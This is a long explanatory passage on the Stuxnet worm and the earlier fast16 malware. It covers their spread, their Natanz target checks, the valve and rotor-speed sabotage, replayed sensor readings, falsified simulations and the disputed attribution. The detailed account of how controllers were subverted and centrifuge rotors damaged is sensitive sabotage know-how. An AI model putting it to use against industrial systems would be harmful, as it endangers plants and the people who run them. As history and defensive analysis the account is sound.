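# Stuxnet: a computer worm with one target and built-in limits on its spread

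## Computer worms, industrial controllers and uranium centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its creators wrote it to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, in the centre of the country. It was discovered in June 2010, and by the end of that September the American security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran. Almost none of these had anything to do with centrifuges, and the destructive part of the program stayed idle on them. The case therefore supports both the argument that programmers can confine a self-copying program's harm to a single target and the competing argument that they cannot confine its spread. People still make both arguments. In *Fully Operational* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record of a July 2025 hearing,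 the chairman opened by crediting the worm with permanently changing the threat to power and water systems. A year after that hearing, WTOP News' *A landmark cyberattack is still a cautionary tale* (2026) described the code as "still being studied, still being debated".

### How a worm gets around

A worm needs a way to get into a computer and to find the next one. Many worms also carry a payload, the code that acts on the victim rather than spreading the worm. A payload might delete files or steal passwords. Stuxnet's payload reprogrammed industrial equipment.

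Worms often enter a computer through a software flaw that lets an outsider run a program without the owner's permission. Once the software's maker knows about a flaw, it can issue a fix that protects computers against attacks through that flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, so even a fully updated computer is vulnerable. Zero-days are scarce, and using one tends to lead to a fix, because anyone who analyzes the worm can find the flaw and report it. Symantec found four in Stuxnet, an unusually large number for a single program.

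Where a worm spreads depends on how it finds new computers. The crudest method is to try internet addresses at random. Addresses in the older, still common format are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion of them. If *V* computers have the flaw and each infected computer tries *s* addresses a second, then early in the outbreak each infected computer finds about *s* × *V* / 2³² new victims a second. With 400,000 vulnerable computers and ten tries a second, each infected computer finds a new victim roughly every 18 minutes, and the number of infected computers doubles about every 12 minutes until the worm is mostly hitting computers that already have it. The worm's author can use this method without knowing anything about the victims, but cannot choose them. The method also cannot infect a computer that is unreachable from the internet.

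A worm can instead spread through local networks and USB sticks. It tries to infect other computers on the same office network through shared printers and folders, and it copies itself onto sticks that people plug in. It spreads as fast as people exchange files and carry sticks between rooms. It follows working relationships, from a supplier to a customer or from an engineer's desk to the factory floor, and a stick can carry it to a computer with no network connection. Stuxnet spread in this way. Because all its network methods worked only locally, Symantec reasoned that its creators must have expected to find their target close to the computers they infected first.

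### From an engineer's laptop to a motor

A program on an office computer cannot break a centrifuge directly, because a programmable logic controller (PLC, or "controller" from here on) sits between them. A controller is a small industrial computer that runs valves, motors and other machinery. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, works through its program and sends out commands.

A controller has no screen or keyboard, so an engineer writes its program on a separate computer. For the Siemens controllers at Natanz, this was an ordinary Windows computer running Step 7, Siemens' programming software. The German control-systems specialist Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that this computer is often a laptop because many controllers have no link to a local network, so the engineer has to go to the cabinet and plug in. The laptop is then the one machine that both handles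 files from outside and can rewrite the controller's program. An attacker who gets into the laptop does not need to break into the controller, because the engineer will connect the two in the normal course of work.

The controller operates physical equipment such as valves and frequency converters, which are power supplies that set the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its current. At Natanz, according to Langner, one controller set the speeds for a group of 164 centrifuges, each with its own motor, while a larger model handled the valves and pressure sensors for up to six such groups, or 984 centrifuges. Changing a few instructions in one controller could therefore affect many centrifuges.

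The plant's operators don't see any of this directly. They sit in a control room and watch separate monitoring software, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Its screens mostly display the plant's operation, though outsiders often think they control it. The software reads a motor's speed from the controller's memory and has no independent connection to the motor, so if someone has tampered with the controller, the screens can still show the plant running normally. Langner points out that Stuxnet changed the industrial process only through the controllers, not through the monitoring systems.

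*Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (Control Global, 2025) criticizes the witnesses at a congressional hearing for discussing network security, when Stuxnet used networks only to reach the controllers and did its damage by physical means.

### Why a centrifuge is easy to break

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the lighter form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with a few percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade material has around 90 percent. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Since the two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, a centrifuge separates them by weight.

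The plant first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 atomic mass units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238, a difference of less than one percent. The gas goes into a tall, thin-walled tube, the rotor, which spins very fast. The heavier molecules crowd slightly more towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One pipe draws off the richer gas (the product) and another the poorer gas (the tails).

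A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so enrichment plants link many of them into a cascade. Centrifuges that process the same gas in parallel form a stage. Each stage passes its product to the next stage in one direction and its tails to the next stage in the other, so the gas gets steadily richer towards one end of the cascade and poorer towards the other. In the years of the attack, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, arranged in four rows of 43 places with eight places empty. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, enriched uranium left after stage 1, and depleted uranium left after stage 15.

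The rotor is the weak part of a centrifuge. It separates better the faster it turns, so designers push it towards the limit of what the material can bear. The IR-1, the model used in these cascades, normally ran at 63,000 revolutions a minute. Langner describes two ways to damage such a rotor, and the makers of Stuxnet tried both.

A centrifuge works at close to a vacuum, and the load on its rotor wall depends on both the rotor's speed and the gas pressure. A small rise in pressure disrupts the flow through the cascade and slightly reduces output. A larger rise lets more gas into the machine and increases the strain on the spinning wall. At about 100 millibar, a tenth of normal air pressure, uranium hexafluoride at room temperature turns solid, and a spinning rotor is unlikely to survive that.

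Any long rotating tube has certain critical speeds at which small imbalances build up into violent shaking, much as a washing machine judders at one point on its way to a full spin. The IR-1 runs above some of its critical speeds, so it has to pass through them whenever it starts or stops. This is tolerable if it happens quickly and rarely, but a rotor can break on any pass. A rotor is therefore at risk from being slowed down and sped up again, as well as from spinning too fast.

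### How Iran kept unreliable machines running

The IR-1 performed poorly even without sabotage. It was based on a European design from the late 1960s and early 1970s that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole, and Langner concludes that Iran never got it to run reliably. He calculates from international inspectors' reports that it delivered at most half its theoretical output, probably because Iran kept the gas pressure low to protect the rotors, which reduced the amount of uranium passing through the machine.

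Iran could mass-produce IR-1 centrifuges faster than they broke. But gas flows between the centrifuges in a cascade, so a crashing rotor in one disturbs the others. Iran therefore used a protection system that kept a cascade running when individual centrifuges failed.

The protection system worked at two levels, the single centrifuge and the stage. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast shut-off valves, one on each of the pipes that joined it to its stage. When a centrifuge began to shake, the valves closed and isolated it. It then ran down and technicians replaced it, while the other machines went on enriching. The control-room display showed running centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. Iran was relaxed enough about the grey dots to let photographers record two of them during a visit by President Ahmadinejad in 2008.

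When the shut-off valves isolated several centrifuges in one stage before anyone could replace them, the gas meant for those machines built up and raised the pressure in the rest. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve as well. If the pressure in the stage exceeded a set limit, a controller opened the valve and let gas escape into a dump line, which enrichment plants normally keep for emptying a cascade in an emergency. Langner calls this a workaround on top of a workaround, though an ingenious one, and thinks Iran could not have enriched uranium continuously without it.

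The arrangement helped an attacker in two ways. First, it put many valves under computer control. Each of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade had three, for a total of 492, not counting the exhaust valves. The design descends from that of Urenco, a European enrichment company, whose original cascade had no such valves. Second, the arrangement made breakage routine, so staff who had seen grey dots since the plant opened had little reason to suspect sabotage when they saw a few more.

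### The attackers and the air gap

The attackers were, by most accounts, the United States and Israel. Neither government has officially acknowledged it, and the researchers who analyzed the code came to no conclusion about who wrote it. The attribution rests on journalism, chiefly The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012). Citing unnamed participants, the newspaper reported that the operation began under President George W. Bush with the code name Olympic Games, that the US National Security Agency and a secret Israeli unit developed the worm, and that President Obama accelerated the attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) paired that article with a Washington Post report in which officials speaking to the Post said the same.

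Later reporting added the Netherlands as a third country involved. Zetter and Modderkolk wrote that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004, and that an Iranian engineer working for the Dutch got into Natanz (*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, 2019). The Times of Israel noted that this account rested on four intelligence sources. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant returned to the story in January 2024, which led to a debate in the Netherlands over how much the Dutch services had known and whether they had properly informed ministers and parliament (*The Stuxnet Operation*, Erasmus University Rotterdam).

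All of this comes from anonymous sources, but the US government's conduct fits what they said. DW reported that in 2013 a retired four-star general became a target of an investigation into the leak of classified information about the attack, which suggests that the operation took place. By March 2015 the inquiry had stalled, according to JTA, partly for fear that a trial would expose Israeli secrets. Some journalists now state the attribution as fact. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* calls Stuxnet a virus that the two countries created. Officials have not gone so far. The chairman's opening statement at the 2025 hearing described the attack on Natanz without naming an attacker.

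The controllers the attackers wanted to reach were behind an air gap, which means the protected system had no network connection to the internet. An air gap stops a worm that scans random addresses, but a person can still carry a worm in on a laptop or other device, as someone had to do with Stuxnet. In a reconstruction it labels as speculation, Symantec says a contractor or an insider brought the worm in, knowingly or not, probably on a removable drive. Langner is scathing about experts who still recommended air gaps as the remedy after Stuxnet had crossed one.

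Once inside the plant, Stuxnet had to operate without guidance. An attacker who breaks into a connected network can try something, see what happens and correct it. Stuxnet could contact its operators from a computer with internet access, but the computers that programmed the controllers probably had none. Its developers therefore had to build in everything needed for the sabotage before releasing it, including the tests for whether it had reached the right plant.

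The attackers therefore had to learn the plant in detail beforehand. Engineers set up each controller for a particular job, so Symantec assumed that the attackers had first obtained design documents, perhaps through a spy or an earlier program, and had then built a copy of the equipment to test their code on. It estimated that the work took five to ten core developers about six months, with many others in support. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner judges that this alone would have made the first version of the attack useless.

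## The first sabotage programs, 2005 to 2008

The earliest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007, more than two years before anyone discovered the worm. It attacked Natanz by closing valves, while the version of 2009 and 2010 changed the speed of the centrifuges. A separate, older program, fast16, was built in the summer of 2005 to falsify the results of engineering calculations. The public did not learn its purpose until the American security company SentinelOne published its report *fast16* in 2026.

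### Fast16 and the falsified simulations

The name fast16 became public in April 2017, nine years before researchers explained what the program did, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed software that NSA operators might find on computers they had hacked, so that they could avoid conflicts with another country's operation. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". That October someone uploaded a copy of the program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. According to Zetter Zero Day, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the copy in 2019. He and a fellow researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, failed for years to work out what it did, and then used AI to find out.

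Fast16 was a worm that searched the local network for other computers running Windows 2000 or XP, copied itself to those with default or weak administrator passwords, and started itself there. Its developers designed it to allow several methods of spreading, but the only recovered copy contains just this method. Before installing itself, it checked for 18 security products and stopped if it found any. Symantec's *Fast16*, an analysis from May 2026, reports that the program attacked only addresses on the internal network, so it could not spread across the internet.

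fast16 had to spread for the deception to last. An engineer who distrusted a result could have exposed the sabotage by repeating the calculation on another computer. If fast16 had reached that computer too, the second result would have been wrong in the same way.

On each infected computer, fast16 inspected programs as Windows read them from the disk. It compared only those with the mark of an Intel compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, against 101 short patterns. When SentinelOne ran the patterns over a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for structural engineering; and MOHID, which models the movement of water. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis, named LS-DYNA as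 the likely target but had no solid evidence. Symantec then confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, a similar program.

Even in those two programs, fast16 did not alter most calculations. An infected copy of LS-DYNA would still have given the right answer for a car bumper test, for example. fast16 acted only if the engineer had chosen one of a few mathematical models for high explosives and the simulated material reached a density that uranium attains under the shock of an implosion bomb. In such a bomb, explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction starts.

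When the conditions held, fast16 lowered the pressures that the simulation calculated. Reversemode reconstructed most of the arithmetic. The inserted code followed the simulation until it had progressed far enough, noted the highest value so far of the quantity it was tracking, and used that value to fix two thresholds, *a* and *b*. In simplified form, it then multiplied each true result by a factor that depended on the tracked quantity *x*. The factor was 1 below *a* and a fixed fraction *r* above *b*. In between it was

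1 − (1 − *r*)(*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*),

which falls in a straight line from 1 to *r*. The false curve therefore parted from the true one gradually, without a jump that an engineer would notice at once.

It is less clear how the engineers interpreted the results. Zetter Zero Day reports that the low pressures would have made a workable bomb design look like a failure. The physicist David Albright, founder of the Institute for Science and International Security, told the site that this would have wasted time and resources and lowered morale. Symantec leaves the direction of the error open, and in its own test the tampered simulation showed the material compressing more than it should have. It also thinks an expert might have noticed that the altered values no longer matched the others.

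Some evidence suggests that somebody did notice. The 101 patterns fall into nine or ten groups, one for each version of the simulation software, and fast16's developers seem to have added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then adapted fast16 to it. If so, the attackers were regularly learning which software their victims used.

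### Date, origin and target of fast16

The date is well supported. Three components of fast16 have build stamps from 6 June, 19 July and 30 August 2005. A developer can forge such stamps, but the program also targets versions of Windows and LS-DYNA from that period, and part of it cannot run on Windows 7 or later. The stamps do not show when the attackers released fast16. Its entry in the NSA's list implies that they released it at some point, because operators would not need to recognise a program that nobody had used.

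That entry is also the main evidence of who made fast16, because its advice to carry on suggests that the NSA recognised the malware as its own or an ally's. SentinelOne names no country. It says the code contains version markings in a style from Unix systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which it takes as a sign of long-serving engineers from a government or military setting. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* goes further, saying that SentinelOne found evidence that the United States may have developed fast16. Zetter Zero Day considers the likely author to be the United States, Israel or another ally.

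The case for an Iranian target is circumstantial. SentinelOne pointed to public reporting on Iran's use of LS-DYNA. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright had searched Iranian scientific publications for computer modelling relevant to nuclear weapons in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (2024). Use of LS-DYNA alone is weak evidence, since it is a commercial program with many ordinary users. Symantec's later finding is much stronger evidence, because few countries were simulating uranium bombs around 2005. Zetter Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran, but Albright, the expert it quotes, told it he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

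It is also uncertain how much of a weapons programme Iran still had by then. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted it in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed that it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations in place of physical tests, which would have left little to sabotage except the simulations.

Work on the valve version of Stuxnet was already under way in 2005, so SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet is true only of the version researchers discovered in 2010.

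### The valve version and its dates

On 3 November 2005, nine weeks after the last build stamp in fast16, someone registered the internet addresses of the four servers that the valve version would contact. The servers were on commercial hosts in the United States, Canada, France and Thailand, and each displayed the home page of a supposed advertising agency with the slogan "Believe What the Mind Can Dream". In *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), Symantec's analysis of this version, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues relied on the registration date because most of the program's build stamps point to around 2001 and look unreliable.

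Zetter Zero Day, a journalistic account, says that the developers ran a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006, and that President Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results. On 15 November 2007 someone submitted a copy of the finished program to a public scanning service. No antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner doubts that any could have done so without a deliberate search, because the file looked like a legitimate or at worst pirated Step 7 project. The only oddity was a missing copyright notice.

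The valve version used no flaw in Windows and spread only through Step 7 project files, in which engineers keep the programs for their controllers. It infected projects on an infected computer's own disk and on any removable drive plugged into that computer. An infected project infected another computer when an engineer opened it in Step 7, but did nothing on a computer without that software. The worm could therefore spread only between people who exchanged Siemens controller projects, on a USB stick or by email. The later rotor-speed version had many more ways to spread.

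The program's operators had little control over it after release. A copy with internet access could report a new infection to their servers and download an updated version, but it could not receive more detailed commands. Copies on the same local network passed updates to one another, so one updated copy on a USB stick could update every infected machine on an isolated network.

The valve version did not contact its servers after 11 January 2009, but it kept spreading until 4 July 2009, its stop date, after which it infected no new machines. Its developers had set that date at least 19 months ahead, since the copy submitted in November 2007 contains it. The earliest known rotor-speed version has a build stamp of 22 June 2009, twelve days before the stop date.

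The worm's stop date did not remove it from files it had already infected. In the year before the 2013 analysis, Symantec still detected a small number of dormant copies in Step 7 projects around the world.

### How it recognised Natanz

An infected engineering computer might not lead to the centrifuges. Before attacking, the program therefore ran a target check, a series of tests for whether it had reached the equipment it was written for. It first checked that the controller was a Siemens 417, the large model that handled the valves and pressure sensors at Natanz.

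The program then read the labels in the engineers' project. A valve is only an address in a controller's memory, so engineers give each device a readable name, usually in the style of a common standard for plant diagrams. The program used these names to recognise the plant and to find the addresses of the valves it would close.

A label had to contain a device type code, a module, a cascade and a device number. The module had to be one of A21 to A28, and public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The cascade had to be a letter from A to R or the corresponding two-digit number, which allows for 18 cascades in a module.

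McDonald and colleagues give the example PV-A21-8-160, in which PV stands for a pressure valve, A21 for the module, 8 for the cascade and 160 for the centrifuge. The example shows the general pattern but does not fully match the researchers' own tables. In those tables, PV marks an auxiliary valve, which serves a whole stage or cascade and has a number from 1 to 25. The valves of a single centrifuge have other codes, such as RV, and the cascade is written as a letter or two digits.

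The device number had to fit the physical layout of a cascade, and the program accepted three ways of numbering the centrifuges:

- a running number through the whole cascade
- a number from 1 to 43 with a letter from A to D, which matches the four rows of 43 places at Natanz
- a four-digit number for the stage and the position within it

The program contained the expected number of centrifuges for each of the 15 stages. In the four-digit numbering scheme, 0304 would pass as the fourth centrifuge in stage 3, but 0305 would fail because that stage had only four.

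It also checked that each cascade had labelled valves for 163 or 164 centrifuges, between 3 and 30 pressure sensors for its stages, and between 2 and 25 auxiliary valves. The program scored each cascade on how well its equipment matched and selected the six with the highest scores. It repeated the whole check whenever an engineer loaded a new program into the controller.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) states that it is unclear why the worm attacked only a third of a module's cascades. Langner found that one of these controllers served up to six cascades, which may explain it.

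A factory elsewhere could easily have owned the same Siemens controller, but the attack would have harmed it only if it also had Natanz's module names, numbering and 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. An accidental match was therefore close to impossible. These strict conditions also made the attack fragile. Langner calls it so over-engineered that the slightest oversight could have left it without effect or, worse for the attackers, crashed the controller's program and alerted the engineers.

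### How the valve attack worked

Once in the controller, the attack code placed itself between the legitimate program and the plant. It intercepted the signals from the sensors and the commands to the valves, and at first passed them on unchanged.

It then waited for the cascades to settle into steady operation, which could take about 30 days. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. Each cascade had to have been running for three days or be out of service. Most pressures had to be in the expected range, and between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had to have opened in the previous two days. Writing that last condition required detailed knowledge of how Natanz ran from day to day.

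When everything matched, the code recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds. During the attack it played this recording in a loop to the legitimate program, and the control-room screens showed the recorded readings. The legitimate program kept issuing commands, but they no longer affected the valves.

The code now closed the shut-off valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each selected cascade. McDonald and colleagues recovered the number for every stage:

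| Stage | Centrifuges | Shut off | Still connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 11 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 12 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 13 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Stage 10, where fresh gas enters, stayed fully open, and the two stages at each end closed completely. Gas kept flowing in but could not leave as product or tails, so the pressure rose in the 54 centrifuges that were still connected. In stages that closed only partly, the code started at a random centrifuge and counted onwards, so a repeated attack could isolate different machines.

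Iran's exhaust valves should have released the excess gas. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the code falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors. The small controllers that operated the exhaust valves would then have read any pressure as normal and kept the valves closed.

The code held this state for at most about two hours, until either the pressure near stage 10 exceeded five times its expected value or a time limit ran out. Then it opened nearly all the auxiliary valves and waited for about three minutes. It blocked any change to the equipment for another seven minutes while the false readings continued. Finally, it reset itself and began waiting for the next opportunity.

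The two main analyses differ over the auxiliary valves. McDonald and colleagues say they control the flow of gas into or out of a stage or the whole cascade. Langner identifies the ones on the stages as the exhaust valves and says they stayed closed throughout the attack. If they were exhaust valves and opened near the end, they would have let gas escape and lowered the pressure.

### How much damage the attackers intended

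McDonald and colleagues conclude that the attack would have seriously damaged the centrifuges and the enrichment system as a whole. They reason from the fivefold rise in pressure, which they think could even turn the uranium gas solid.

Langner thinks the attackers took great care to avoid such a catastrophe. If they had wanted one, they could have closed the valves and let the pressure rise until the gas solidified. That would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once, and Iranian engineers examining the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily. The code monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, probably through their vibration sensors, so that it could stop the attack in time. Langner concludes that the aim was to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during an attack. Such failures would have looked like the plant's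 routine ones.

The structure of the code favours Langner's interpretation. An attack meant to wreck the plant in one run would not need a pressure limit, a time limit or a return to the waiting state. The false readings would also have been of little use after hundreds of machines had crashed together. The pressure limit is the weak point in this interpretation, because it allowed a rise that Symantec's researchers considered dangerous to the whole system. The developers may have misjudged how much pressure an IR-1 could withstand, or accepted the risk. The Institute for Science and International Security takes a position between the two, arguing that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious.

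Nobody has established whether the valve attack worked. McDonald and colleagues take the attackers' later change of method as a sign that the attack did not fully meet their goals.

### The engineer who may have carried it in

The early version could spread only through Step 7 projects, so someone had to bring it close to its target. Langner concluded from the code that this person had to install it directly, most likely on an engineer's portable computer, or hand over a USB stick with an infected project.

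In January 2024 de Volkskrant named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer, as the man it believed had done this. Its two-year investigation drew on interviews with dozens of people, according to HITB's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited him in 2005. Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reported that his wife was Iranian and had relatives in Iran, and that he also did business there. The news site Babel adds that he worked for a transport company in Dubai, which gave him a way to deliver special equipment to Iran. He died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates, only weeks after the attack according to OODA Loop.

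De Volkskrant had first believed that the infiltrator was an Iranian engineer, as Zetter and Modderkolk reported in 2019. Accounts also differ on the date of the sabotage. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* puts it in 2008, while Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) puts it in 2007. Zetter Zero Day also gives the autumn of 2007, but attributes the installation only to a "Dutch mole". That timing would fit the copy that reached the scanning service in November.

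The means of delivery is the least convincing part of the story. OODA Loop reports that van Sabben allegedly installed the worm on a water pump at Natanz, but notes that the exact method remains unclear. The valve version infected Windows computers that ran Step 7, not pumps. This is a guess, but the story could still be true if the pump came with its own controller and an infected project file, which an engineer at the plant then opened.

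Van Sabben may not have known what he was carrying. Cyber Daily reports that neither he nor the AIVD knew the details of the operation or the nature of the program. Dutch News, citing de Volkskrant, reports that neither the government of the day nor the parliamentary committee for the secret services knew a Dutchman had released the worm. But the Dutch magazine Computable says it is unclear what the prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, knew, and that he declined to comment.

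Several members of parliament asked for an investigation. The academic Voermans objected on Leiden University's website (2024) that such a secret mission could have brought the Netherlands into direct conflict with Iran. Erasmus University Rotterdam published a response to the affair arguing that the Dutch services are unlikely to have acted on their own.

Almost all these reports retell the same newspaper investigation, so their number adds little to the evidence. The code supports the claim that a person carried the early version in, but it does not show who. In 2013, long before the press named van Sabben, Langner suggested that the attackers made the next version spread on its own because they could no longer infect the computers of authorized staff directly. The death of a courier could be one reason they lost that access.

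## How the 2009 version recognised its target and damaged centrifuges

The rotor-speed version, which infected its first computers in June 2009, attacked the small controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges' motors, whereas its predecessor had attacked the large ones that worked the valves. Its target check was also much simpler. It looked only for a certain set of equipment running at a certain speed, and no longer for Natanz's own labels and cascade layout.

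### The target check

The worm could reach a controller only through a computer with Step 7, though it could copy itself onwards from computers without it. Where it found Step 7, it replaced the component that carries programs and data between the software and the controller. Symantec counted 109 functions in this component. The worm's substitute passed 93 of them straight to the original and intercepted the other 16, so the engineer's work went on as usual.

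Every 15 minutes the worm tested the controller that the engineer had been working with. The controller had to be a Siemens 315, a small general-purpose model. Langner's *How to Hijack a Controller* gives the 315's memory as 256 kilobytes, compared with 30 megabytes for the 417 that the valve version attacked.

The worm then read the controller's stored configuration, which lists the attached hardware. It looked for a specific Siemens communications module that links the controller to Profibus, an industrial network for motors, valves and sensors. Each type of Profibus device has an identification number that an industry body issues to the manufacturer. The worm searched for two of these numbers, one for a frequency converter from Fararo Paya, a company in Tehran, and the other for converters from Vacon in Finland. To proceed, it had to find at least 33 converters in total, from either maker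 or both. It carried two nearly identical attack routines, one for each make, and used the one that matched the more common make.

By August 2010 Symantec knew that the worm altered controllers, but it did not know why until a Dutch Profibus specialist answered its call for help. That November, Symantec's *Stuxnet breakthrough* reported that the worm searched for frequency converters.

The numbers in the code fit a Natanz cascade. The attack routine could handle up to six communications modules with 31 converters each, or 186 converters. According to Langner, each of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade had its own converter, so a cascade would have needed six modules, because five could serve only 155 converters. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, allowed for as few as two converters per cascade and inferred that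 the worm was aimed at a whole module of 18 cascades. The code's capacity of 186 converters fits Langner's account better. The threshold of 33 is just above the 31 converters that one communications module can serve, but nobody has explained why the developers chose it.

If a 315 controller failed any of these tests, the worm did not attack it. Langner found that the worm loaded its attack code only onto controllers that matched its target. The infected computer still went on spreading the worm and testing controllers.

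The last test checked the motors' speed, which only code inside the controller could read. The worm therefore installed the attack code before this test, and that code monitored the converters' reports to check that the motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). If a plant had the right hardware but slower motors, the worm would have altered its controllers, but the attack code would never have acted.

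These motors turn once per cycle, so multiplying the frequency by 60 gives revolutions per minute:

| Frequency | Revolutions per minute | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 120 | Lowest speed the attack ordered |
| 807 Hz | 48,420 | Lower limit of the target check |
| 1,007 Hz | 60,420 | Speed at which Iran often ran the IR-1 |
| 1,064 Hz | 63,840 | Nominal speed of the IR-1 |
| 1,210 Hz | 72,600 | Upper limit of the target check |
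| 1,410 Hz | 84,600 | Highest speed the attack ordered |

The two IR-1 speeds come from officials who spoke to Albright's institute. They said Iran ran the machines below their nominal speed so that fewer would break.

### Thirteen days, then twenty-seven

The attack code did not act as soon as it found fast motors. Once a minute it counted the converters' reports that met its conditions and added the result to a running total, with a maximum of 60 a minute. The total started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104. At the full rate, the first wait was

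(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 ≈ 18,533 minutes, or about 12.9 days.

After an attack the total went back to zero, not to its original starting value, so every later wait was longer:

2,299,104 / 60 ≈ 38,318 minutes, or about 26.6 days.

A full cascade would easily have reached the maximum of 60 reports a minute. At a plant with only the minimum of 33 converters, each adding one report a minute, the first attack would have come after about 23 days, and each later one after about 48 more.

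When the total was high enough, the code waited two more hours and then began. Once one controller had finished its wait, the infected Windows computer connected to it signalled the other connected controllers to start immediately. Langner thinks this could have changed the speed of up to six cascades at the same time.

The code alternated between two attacks. The first commanded the motors to run at 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. The second, about 27 days later, commanded them to slow to 2 Hz and then return to 1,064 Hz, which took 50 minutes. Each attack therefore recurred roughly every 53 days.

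### What the speed changes did to a rotor

To speed up a motor, the code raised the maximum frequency stored in its converter and ordered the converter to run at 100 percent of that maximum. According to Albright and colleagues, the code also turned off the converters' warnings and safety controls.

Overspeed strains the rotor's wall. In a thin spinning tube, the rotation alone produces a stress of

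*σ* = *ρv*²,

where *ρ* is the density of the material and *v* is the speed of the wall. At 1,064 Hz the wall of an IR-1 moves at 334 metres per second, and at 1,410 Hz it moves at 443. The stress rises with the square of the speed, so it would have increased by about 76 percent. Albright and colleagues put the limit for the IR-1's aluminium tubes at 440 to 450 metres per second. A rotor that reached 1,410 Hz would probably have flown apart.

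The rotor may not have had time to reach the commanded frequency. For most of the attack, the code set the Vacon converters to accelerate by 0.3525 Hz per second, or about 317 Hz in 15 minutes. If the increase was steady, a rotor that started at 1,064 Hz would have reached 1,381 Hz, a wall speed of 434 metres per second, and one that started at 1,007 Hz would have reached 1,324 Hz. Albright and colleagues note that either speed might still have broken the rotor by taking it through a critical speed above its normal range.

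Langner also doubts that the first attack destroyed many rotors. Otherwise there would have been little point in attacking the same machines by another method a month later.

The slowdown exploited the critical speeds below the normal range, which the rotor had to cross while slowing down and again while speeding up. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, add that the rotor can lose its balance and crash if a centrifuge runs down with uranium gas still inside. Enrichment plants therefore empty their centrifuges quickly when something goes wrong, and Symantec's Eric Chien told them that the worm had no code to stop plants from doing so.

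How far the rotors slowed is as uncertain as how far they sped up. Langner writes that the attack brought them almost to a standstill. Albright and colleagues thought the machines might slow so gradually that they lost less than 200 Hz before the attack ended. A rotor that started at its nominal speed would then have stayed above about 864 Hz and might have avoided some or all of the critical speeds.

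The attackers left Iran's cascade protection system working, so it could still limit the damage a broken rotor did to neighbouring centrifuges. Langner points out that they could have disabled the system with a small piece of the valve attack, which they had already written. He takes this as evidence that they did not want to wreck whole cascades at once. That is plausible, although disabling the system would have meant attacking a second kind of controller at the same moment, and the two attacks were not coordinated.

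### Suspended control and hidden code

The controller runs its program in a loop, and the worm put its own instructions at the start of that loop. During an attack, these instructions ended each pass before the controller reached the plant's program, so the plant's program did not run for up to 50 minutes.

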